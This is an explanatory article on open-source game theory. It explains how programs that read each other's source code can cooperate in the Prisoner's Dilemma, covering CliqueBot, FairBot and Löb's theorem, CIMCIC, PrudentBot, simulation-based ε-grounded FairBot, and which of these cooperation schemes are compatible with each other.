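# Designing agents that cooperate under several distinct source-code cooperation schemes

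## Programs that read each other before they act

Open-source game theory is the study of games in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who choose separately both do badly, while two programs that read each other can both do well. Since the 1980s researchers have found several quite different designs for such programs. Nearly all of them cooperate with copies of themselves, but they may not cooperate with a program of another design. This becomes a practical problem when the two programs come from developers who have never spoken to each other.

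### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell goes to the player whose actions label the rows, and the second goes to the other player.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own disk closed while the other's is open.

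Defecting gives a player 4 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is better whatever the other player does, so it "strictly dominates" cooperation. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds two weaker arguments for defecting: it guarantees at least 1 point, while cooperating may give none, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone). Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

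Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the argument holds only if the payoffs already include everything the players care about. If defecting also damages a player's reputation, the payoffs should include that damage, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The program game

Now suppose that each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the source code of the other as input, runs, and outputs C or D. The table then pays the two players according to the two outputs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, which uses the same payoffs as the table above, writes this compactly. If the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, player i receives

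uᵢ( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) ),

where p₁(p₂) is the action that p₁ outputs after reading p₂. This is a program game. A program equilibrium, the name that Tennenholtz gave it, is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The model can be taken fairly literally. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld imagines a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities and publishes the system's code so that others can base their own giving on it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes experiments in which language-model agents write strategies in Python, exchange the code and let the strategies play.

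The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against a counterpart that always defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that every equilibrium in definite actions of the original game is also an equilibrium between programs that ignore their input. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium even though reading code makes better outcomes possible.

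The model assumes that the code each program reads is the code that actually runs, so it does not cover a developer who publishes one program and runs another. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption", and it fails for a deployed AI model that outsiders can query but whose weights they never see.

It also assumes that every program produces an action. This assumption can fail, because the obvious strategy is to simulate the counterpart, and two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever. Rubinstein (1998), in *Computability Restraints*, a chapter of a textbook on bounded rationality, notes that the ordinary description of a game does not specify what happens when a player never moves. He therefore gives each player a default action for when the program does not halt or outputs something meaningless, and admits that the choice is arbitrary.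 Howard sets a time limit. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so that every program halts, and imposes a very large penalty on anyone whose program is not valid code.

Oesterheld allows either programs that are sure to halt or a default action for those that don't, and his example of a default is defection. Defection is the safer default in a real program. If a program cooperated when it ran out of time, someone could pad a DefectBot with enough junk code to exhaust that program's time limit and get a payoff of 4.

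### Cooperation between copies

CliqueBot, also called Cooperate with Copies, is the simplest program that uses its input well. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it, CliqueBot cooperates if the counterpart's source code is byte-for-byte identical to its own.

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if counterpart_code == my_code:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The comparison treats the two programs as text. Tennenholtz traces this idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

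When two copies of CliqueBot play each other, their texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3 each. This is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching programs. Any program with different text fails the comparison, so CliqueBot defects against it, and it earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Cooperation here doesn't require repeated play, a contract or goodwill. The dominance argument for defection doesn't apply because it holds the other player's action fixed, whereas a player who switches programs here also changes what the counterpart does.

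Howard, who called the program MIRROR, put it in an imaginary tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each playing every other once. With the payoffs used here, each defector scores 9 points from nine games. Each MIRROR scores 17: 3 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors. (Howard's own payoffs were slightly different and gave 13 against 9.)

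A program cannot simply store its own full text for comparison, because the stored text would have to contain itself. Howard solves this by writing the instructions twice, first as instructions and then inside quotation marks. The program checks that the counterpart's text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks. If so, the two programs are identical. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Oesterheld, like the code above, instead gives each program its own source as a second input, and remarks that the same results hold without this shortcut.

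Several people discovered this program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard learned of only as his own was about to go to print. Howard credits the economist K. G. Binmore with the underlying idea of players who can recognize each other's type, as if each had the number that encodes its program written on its forehead. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Rubinstein included the self-recognizing machine in his 1998 textbook. Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and showed that, in any game, text comparison can sustain every combination of strategies that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

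### One comment breaks it

Suppose a second developer has the same idea and writes the same program, but is tidier.

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    # cooperate with exact copies
    if counterpart_code == my_code:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The comment changes the program's text but not what it computes. When the two versions meet, each finds a mismatch and defects, so the developers get 1 each instead of 3. Critch gives this example and adds that a C++ version and a Python version will also defect against each other. Howard saw in 1988 that a few extra spaces would split a population of self-recognizing programs into types that cooperate only among themselves. Oesterheld mentions in the AXRP interview that rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" is enough to break cooperation.

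Each developer could have gained 2 points by submitting the other's exact text. But if both had tried that, they would have swapped programs, and the two texts still would not have matched.

If the developers can talk beforehand, one can simply send the other the file. Howard also suggested a looser test, in which a program compares only its Prisoner's Dilemma subroutine with its counterpart's. Two otherwise different programs could then cooperate, but the subroutines must still match exactly, so their developers must still have copied from the same place.

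### Several schemes, one program

Later designs no longer compare program texts, so they can cooperate despite differences in comments, spacing or programming language. Some search for a mathematical proof that the counterpart will cooperate. Another simulates the counterpart and, most of the time, copies its action. None of these designs has replaced the others, and independent developers may choose different ones. Oesterheld compares CliqueBot with four of the newer designs and finds mutual defection in every pairing. A developer who wants a program to cooperate widely may therefore have to build in more than one test.

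The idea is nearly as old as CliqueBot. Howard imagined a "superior" program on a fast computer that predicts what any slower program will do and then does the same. He suggested that a program written for a slow computer should store a listing of the superior program and compare its counterpart first with that listing, then with its own source code. It cooperates if either matches and defects otherwise. This program cooperates with two kinds of counterpart but defects against every other slow program, including those that implement the same recipe in slightly different code.

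A small vocabulary makes it easier to be exact about such programs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart | The program on the other side of the interaction | When CliqueBot plays DefectBot, its counterpart is DefectBot |
| Cooperation scheme | A rule by which a program decides, from a counterpart's code or behavior, whether to cooperate | "Cooperate with exact copies" |
| Recognizer | The part of a program that carries out the test belonging to one scheme | The line of CliqueBot that compares the two texts |
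| Multi-scheme agent | One program that contains recognizers for several schemes | Howard's program for a slow computer, which has two |
| Exploited | Cooperating while the counterpart defects | CooperateBot against DefectBot, which gets 0 |
| Sound recognizer | One that accepts a counterpart only if it really cooperates with the very program doing the testing | CliqueBot's comparison, since an exact copy runs the same comparison and also cooperates |
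| Coverage | The set, or share, of counterparts with which a program reaches mutual cooperation | Four of nine opponents for each MIRROR in Howard's tournament |

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Suppose a developer wants a new program and CliqueBot to cooperate with each other, so the new program stores CliqueBot's text and cooperates with any counterpart that matches it. The new program is not a copy of CliqueBot, so CliqueBot defects and gets 4, while the new program gets 0. Barasz and colleagues say that a list of approved counterparts should contain only programs that would cooperate with the program holding the list. They also regard such lists as brittle, because all the reasoning about whom to trust has to happen before the program runs.

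Recognizers that look for a label fail more crudely. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which several entries searched the counterpart's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the words and defected anyway. Howard compares this weakness to the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible mark and a tendency to help others who have it. A mutant that has the mark but doesn't help others does very well. CliqueBot's label is its entire program, so no program can carry the label and behave differently.

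Either safety or broad coverage is easy to achieve alone. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no counterpart ever defects while it cooperates. DefectBot meets that standard but has zero coverage. CooperateBot reaches mutual cooperation with every program that cooperates with it, but every DefectBot exploits it. Howard called it "a genuine problem" to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming exploitable.

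Sound recognizers partly solve this problem. If all of a program's recognizers are sound, and it cooperates only when at least one of them accepts the counterpart, then no counterpart can exploit it. Keeping the recognizers sound is difficult because adding a new one changes the program that contains it. Counterparts read the changed code and may respond differently, so a recognizer that was sound in the old program may not be sound in the new one. CliqueBot is the extreme case, since adding any second recognizer to it makes every original copy stop cooperating with it.

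## The main ways for a program to recognize a cooperator

A program can recognize a cooperator by comparing the counterpart's code with stored texts, searching for a proof about what the code will do, or running the code. Comparing texts is quick but accepts very few programs. Proofs and simulations accept many more, but both must handle a counterpart that is running the same kind of test on the program.

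### Comparing texts

CliqueBot's test takes about as long as reading the two programs once, and it never has to work out what either of them does. It does need its own text. Howard's trick of writing the instructions twice is an example of quining, in which a program reconstructs its own source code. Two lines of Python are enough:

```
t = 't = %r\nmy_code = t %% t'
my_code = t % t
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap in it, marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and the result is exactly the text of these two lines. A programmer can build CliqueBot this way by adding the comparison to both the program and the template. The trick doesn't depend on Python, because Kleene's recursion theorem, which Barasz and colleagues point to, guarantees the same thing for computable functions in general. The programs described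 below also need the trick, because they refer to themselves.

A list of accepted programs widens the test a little:

```
ACCEPTED = [text_1, text_2]

def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if counterpart_code == my_code or counterpart_code in ACCEPTED:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Checking the opponent's text against the list still takes little compute. The text of FairBot, the first of the proof-based programs below, belongs on the list because FairBot can easily prove that a program with FairBot on its list will cooperate with it. CliqueBot's text doesn't belong there, since CliqueBot wouldn't cooperate back.

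Two developers' programs cannot each list the other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other. The developers can get around this by quining or by listing a pattern instead of a full text, but a careless pattern may also match a program that defects. For example, if both programs delete all spaces before comparing, two Python programs that behave differently can become the same text, because indentation determines which lines belong to an `if`.

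Searching the code for a telltale string is an even looser test, and it isn't sound. But Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, thought such hacks can be better than nothing when programs have little time to compute, as in a tournament he entered that disqualified any program that ran too long.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its counterpart cooperates with it. In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev first worked out how FairBot plays against itself. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A number can encode a program's text, so PA can express claims about what a program outputs. A computer can check any proposed proof.

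```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if find_proof("counterpart(me) == C"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

As long as PA proves nothing false, FairBot cooperates only when its counterpart does, so no counterpart can exploit it. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do. Around 95% predicted that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

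In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem in logic that M. H. Löb proved in 1955. In words: if PA proves that "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Write ⊢ for "proves" and □P for the claim that PA contains a proof of P. Then the theorem is

if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem implies that PA cannot prove □P → P for every P, even though this only means that PA's proofs can be trusted. If PA did, it would also prove every P, including the false ones.

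Barasz and colleagues give a proof for two FairBots whose text may differ. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). If PA proves that FairBot₁ cooperates, FairBot₂ will find the proof and cooperate, and the same holds the other way round. This follows from reading the two programs.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of step 1.
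3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains steps 3 and 2.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Step 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "A ∧ B" in the place of P.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds its half of this result and returns C.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which avoids an endless chain of each program reasoning about the other's reasoning. This sentence, Ψ, is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P", or □Ψ → P. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can then prove that Ψ has a proof, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of P. So PA ⊢ □Ψ → □P. Together with the theorem's premise, □P → P, this gives □Ψ → P. That is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ. It therefore also proves □Ψ, and hence P.

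This works even if the two programs are written differently and in different languages. They can even use different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms can prove everything that some common system proves, and that this system is strong enough for the argument above. Cooperation also doesn't depend much on certainty. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 when q is 0.99.

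### Limited proof searches

No algorithm can tell in every case whether PA proves a given statement. As Oesterheld notes, FairBot as defined above is therefore not really a program. A version that can run needs a proof budget k and gives up after checking every possible proof of up to k characters:

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    for text in all_strings_up_to(k):
        if is_valid_proof(text, "counterpart(me) == C"):
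            return "C"
    return "D"
```

This is the version that Critch named DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Löb's theorem in its ordinary form doesn't apply to it, because a proof may exist and still be too long to find. Critch proved a bounded form of the theorem to deal with this. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let □ₘP mean that P has a proof of at most m characters. Suppose the proof system can show, for all k above some threshold, that

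□_f(k) p[k] → p[k],

where f(k) grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of k. Then the system also proves p[k] for all k above some second threshold. To apply this to DUPOC, take p[k] to be "two copies of DUPOC with budget k cooperate", and let f(k) = k. A short enough proof of cooperation would make both copies cooperate, so the premise holds, and for every large enough budget they do cooperate. The two budgets don't have to be equal, as Oesterheld and Filan mention in the AXRP interview, as long as each is big enough for the proof.

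The cost is a bigger problem. Searching through all strings takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 64 characters there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ strings of length 100, and a formal proof about a real program would be far longer than that. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to the theorem. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, each finishes in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that a version with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer, and listed building one as an open problem. (A counterpart could also supply the proof itself, which "Letting counterparts prove their cooperation policy" takes up.)

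FairBot defects when the budget is too small. This is the safe way to fail, but a counterpart then has to be easy to analyze as well as cooperative. Critch and colleagues call this "legible" cooperation, and note that FairBot does not reward a cooperator made of "spaghetti code". Oesterheld, who likes the proof-based programs, doubts that people can prove much about the programs they actually use. He and Filan treat the theory partly as a metaphor for agents that have good but informal beliefs about each other.

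CUPOD reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the counterpart defects.

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if find_proof("counterpart(me) == D", budget=k):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot. It never defects against a counterpart that cooperates with it, since that would require a proof of something false. But it can be exploited, because it cooperates whenever it fails to find a proof that its counterpart defects. With a budget of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a budget of a billion, it finds the proof and gets 1. A DefectBot whose author has made the code hard enough to analyze will still exploit it.

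Against a copy of itself, CUPOD does worse than FairBot. Critch and colleagues show that for large k both copies defect, although one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to cooperate by default. The argument is the same as for FairBot with C and D exchanged. A short proof of mutual defection would cause mutual defection, so by the bounded theorem there is such a proof. Oesterheld says in the interview that the logic doesn't depend on which label is the good outcome. Two copies that each look for a proof of some action will both take that action, so a designer has to make them look for a proof of cooperation.

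### CIMCIC

FairBot has to prove that the counterpart cooperates. CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues introduced, has to prove only that the counterpart cooperates if CIMCIC does.

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if find_proof("if me(counterpart) == C then counterpart(me) == C", budget=k):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

This is still safe. CIMCIC cooperates only if it has proved that its own cooperation implies the counterpart's, so whenever it cooperates, the counterpart does too.

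When CIMCIC meets an exact copy of itself, the two halves of the conditional are the same statement, and "if X then X" has a very short proof. If the other program differs only in spacing or other details that don't affect its output, PA can first prove that the two programs do the same thing. This is why Oesterheld used CIMCIC in the AXRP interview to explain proof-based cooperation without "crazy logic".

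If the two implementations have less in common, we can again use Löb's theorem to show that they cooperate. Let A and B now be the statements that the first and second CIMCIC cooperate. A proof of A ∧ B would yield proofs of both "if A then B" and "if B then A", which would make both programs cooperate. So PA proves that □(A ∧ B) implies A ∧ B, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

CIMCIC takes about as much compute to run as FairBot and fails in the same way when its counterpart is too hard to analyze. Its condition is logically weaker, so whenever FairBot could find a proof, an only slightly longer proof of CIMCIC's conditional also exists. Like FairBot, CIMCIC cooperates with CooperateBot, because the conditional is true whenever the counterpart cooperates.

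### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 points by cooperating with CooperateBot, when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues take this seriously because so much of the world behaves like CooperateBot. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus is technically "cooperating", because it could mutate and put the person in hospital but almost certainly won't, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

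Oesterheld is less sure that a program should defect against CooperateBot when the other program's developer has thought about the game. Such a developer might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. In a tournament, he would still expect most CooperateBots to be mistakes and would try to exploit them.

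PrudentBot adds a second condition to FairBot's:

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if (find_proof_in_PA("counterpart(me) == C") and
        find_proof_in_PA_plus_1("counterpart(DefectBot) == D")):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot remains unexploitable because it requires a proof that the counterpart cooperates. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent (that it never proves a contradiction).

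The extra axiom is needed because FairBot defects against DefectBot when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot will defect therefore requires proving that PA contains no such proof. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent, in which case it would prove everything. Ruling out such a proof thus amounts to proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent. PA+1 can, because it has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

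The same reasoning proves that two copies of PrudentBot cooperate. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so each copy passes the other's second test. A proof in PA+1 is a finite text that PA can check, so PA also proves that the second test succeeds. Only the first test remains, and it is the same as FairBot's, so Löb's theorem applies as before. If the second test used PA alone, PrudentBot would defect against its own copies. Barasz and colleagues add that the second test may use a system much stronger than PA+1, which could let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

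To provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot, a program must test how its counterpart behaves towards some third program. Barasz and colleagues show that if a program decides solely by what it can prove about the counterpart's behavior towards it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because FairBot's cooperation with the program is then provable too, so the program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

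PrudentBot needs two searches instead of one. It also rejects any counterpart whose defection against DefectBot is too hard to prove, including some that would have cooperated. Filan says in the AXRP interview that designers would have to coordinate on their proof systems, because it is difficult for other programs to prove things about a program that uses too strong a system. Oesterheld calls the DefectBot test "hacky". A program should find out whether its counterpart would still cooperate if the program itself defected, and the counterpart's behavior toward DefectBot is only indirect evidence of that.

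It is also less clear that PrudentBot still works when its proof search is bounded. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that, with suitable parameters, all their theorems hold for bounded versions of their programs, but Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to prove this for all of them. Oesterheld notes that the details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot and leave open problems. So a developer who builds PrudentBot may have to supply a bounded proof of self-cooperation, while FairBot and CIMCIC already have one.

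### Simulating the counterpart

Running the counterpart and copying its action is a much more obvious idea than any of these. `run(p, q)` denotes the action program p takes after reading program q.

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    return run(counterpart_code, my_code)
```

A program can run the other program and copy its action. This works well if the other developer has seen the program and is choosing a reply, since the best reply is then a program that cooperates. Against a copy of itself, however, the program never returns an action, because every run starts another. A time limit makes it stop but does not ensure cooperation. If every program returns D (defect) when its time runs out, the innermost run returns D and all the others copy it.

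Oesterheld (2018) fixed this in *Robust program equilibrium* with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the counterpart.

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(counterpart_code, my_code)
```

When two copies meet, each nested run has a chance ε of stopping the chain. The probability that a chain goes on for more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The run that stops returns C, the run above it copies that C, and so on to the top. So both programs cooperate with probability 1, even if ε is tiny. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The ε step corresponds to the first round.

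The expected number of runs in a chain is 1/ε. At ε = 0.01 that is 100 runs, counting the program itself and an average of 99 simulations. Each player's program starts its own chain, so the whole game takes about 200 runs. Every run repeats any step that comes before the simulation, so a one-second check there would add about 100 seconds for each player.

A smaller ε makes the ε-grounded FairBot slower, but a larger one loses it more points against defectors. DefectBot always defects, so the ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 point when it simulates DefectBot and 0 when it cooperates outright. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 − ε, which is ε less than a program that always defects would get.

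| ε | Expected runs per chain | Runs that suffice in 99% of games | Expected payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 0.999 | 1.003 |

A real program will also need a limit on the depth of the chain. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a program returns D if it reaches 1,000 nested runs. About one chain in 23,000 will get that far, and every run above it will return D too. This is rare enough to ignore in most uses, but a developer who lowers ε without raising the limit will see it more often.

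There is also an upper bound on ε, above which defecting against the program becomes profitable. Suppose a counterpart cooperates with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 1 point to start with, plus 3 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. The counterpart's expected payoff is therefore

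1 + 3c − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

The formula gives 1 + 3ε when the counterpart always defects (q = 0) and 3 when it always cooperates (q = 1). Since the formula is linear in q, no mixture of the two can beat both. Cooperating is therefore a best reply as long as 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 2/3. Oesterheld gives this bound for both programs and adds that one of them may have ε = 0, since a single program that sometimes stops is enough to end the chain. The bound hardly constrains a real design, which would use a much smaller ε.

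The ε-grounded FairBot simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart cooperates with it. Its main advantage for programs that are hard to interpret is that it doesn't require a proof about their code. Its recognizer isn't strictly sound, because it deliberately cooperates with probability ε without running the simulation, and because a counterpart that randomizes may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game. Like FairBot, the ε-grounded version also cooperates with CooperateBot.

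Researchers disagree about whether simulation takes less computation than proof. Oesterheld argued in 2018 that it does. Critch and colleagues answer that a proof search can skip the loop that simulations have to go through if it tries the right hypothesis first. Filan made a similar complaint in the AXRP interview, where Oesterheld largely agreed that a long chain of simulations is wasteful and suggested a compiler that recognizes when both programs are ε-grounded FairBots. The compiler could then skip the runs, either by drawing the chain's length at random or by determining that the answer will be C. Which method takes less computation thus depends on how much each program recognizes in advance, and simulation seems more realistic for an unfamiliar and complicated counterpart.

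### Running several simulations

The ε-grounded FairBot is limited to one simulation per run. If there are three players and each program simulates both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the simulations multiply faster than they stop. A program that also simulates itself, to take account of its own previous move, has the same problem.

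*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by making all the simulations stop together. Its programs take a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as an extra input. In the simplest setting, all players share the same list.

```
def act(programs, numbers):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below epsilon
    history = []
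    for t in 1, ..., T:
        shorter = numbers without its first (T + 1 - t) entries
        history.append([run(p, programs, shorter) for p in programs])
    return policy(history)
```

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.004. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so T = 3. The program first simulates every player's program, giving each the list with its first three entries removed. That list starts with 0.004, so every simulated program has T = 0 and acts without simulating any others. The program then repeats this with two entries removed (T = 1) and finally with one removed (T = 2). It chooses its action based on the record of these three simulated rounds. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, just as a player in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

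The policy can be any rule for playing a repeated game, including rules that the ε-grounded FairBot cannot imitate because it sees only a single move. One example is grim trigger, which cooperates until any player defects and then defects forever.

These programs halt with probability 1, but their expected running time is infinite if at least two of them have ε below 1/2, because the tree of simulations grows exponentially. Most of the simulations are duplicates, since n players produce only n different simulations per imaginary round. A program that stores and reuses each result therefore has a finite expected running time. If the policies themselves are quick to compute, that time is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value any player uses.

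Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a shared list of random numbers, simulation can sustain almost everything that text comparison can. It supports any achievable combination of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than the others could force on that player. The programs can punish a player for using private random numbers, which would let the player's real action differ from the simulated one.

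Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to supply its own to the programs it simulates, so the simulated actions may differ from the real ones. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who split 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. If one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, the other two detect this independently, and too often only one of them hires a lawyer. The defector's expected payoff is at least 10.65 pieces whatever the others' policies are, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. No simulation-based program that meets some mild halting conditions can fix this without shared randomness.

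The Prisoner's Dilemma used here doesn't have this problem, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, as in the formula for the bound on ε. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, private random numbers are enough to sustain any outcome that gives each player strictly more than the others could hold that player to. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome, since it gives each player 3 points and the other player could hold them to 1.

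## Finding out which schemes already cooperate with each other

Some schemes already cooperate with each other, so a program that implements one may reach mutual cooperation with the others without extra code to recognize them. The table shows the actions two of the programs described above take when they meet, with the row program's action first. All programs that search for proofs have the same large budget.

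| | CliqueBot | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, mostly D | ? |
| **FairBot** | | C, C | C, C | C, C* | C, C | D, C |
| **CIMCIC** | | | C, C | C, C* | C, C | ? |
| **PrudentBot** | | | | C, C* | C, C if θ ≤ 1 − ε | D, ? |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | | | | | C, C | ? |
| **CUPOD** | | | | | | D, D |

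A question mark means that neither Oesterheld, nor Critch and colleagues, nor Duclaux and colleagues settle the action or outcome. An asterisk marks an outcome that holds for unlimited proof searches but may fail for finite ones.

CliqueBot's row is the easiest to explain because CliqueBot defects against any program whose source code differs from its own. FairBot finds no proof that CliqueBot cooperates, since that claim is false, and PrudentBot's first test fails for the same reason. CIMCIC finds no proof that its own cooperation would imply CliqueBot's. If it found one, it would cooperate while CliqueBot defected, which would make the proved statement false.

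The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CliqueBot with probability ε and otherwise copies its defection, just as it does with DefectBot. Adding a test to the other program cannot make any of these pairs cooperate.

### Four schemes that fit together

Oesterheld proved in 2022 that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and with copies of themselves. The theorem requires 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, where θ is a setting of PrudentBot explained below. Each pair is also a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more against any of the four than it would from mutual cooperation.

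Earlier work had shown that some of the proof-based programs cooperate with each other. More surprisingly, they also cooperate with a program that simulates its counterpart and never proves anything. To show this for FairBot, let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, and B the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. PA ⊢ □B → A. If PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
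2. PA ⊢ A → B. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. If FairBot cooperates, it returns C either way.
3. PA ⊢ □B → B. This chains steps 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to step 3.

FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, so the ε-grounded FairBot does too. Oesterheld explains this by comparing playing against the ε-grounded FairBot to playing against a copy. FairBot doesn't run its counterpart, so the ε-grounded FairBot runs FairBot at most once, although that run includes FairBot's whole proof search.

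Oesterheld mostly ignores proof budgets for simplicity, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem also covers this pair. If p[k] is the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a FairBot that has budget k", then steps 1 to 3 still hold with □ₖ in place of □. This gives the premise of the bounded theorem, so the two programs cooperate for every large enough k.

CIMCIC doesn't even need Löb's theorem against the ε-grounded FairBot. It has to prove the conditional in step 2, with CIMCIC in FairBot's place, and the proof only has to follow the few lines of the ε-grounded FairBot's code.

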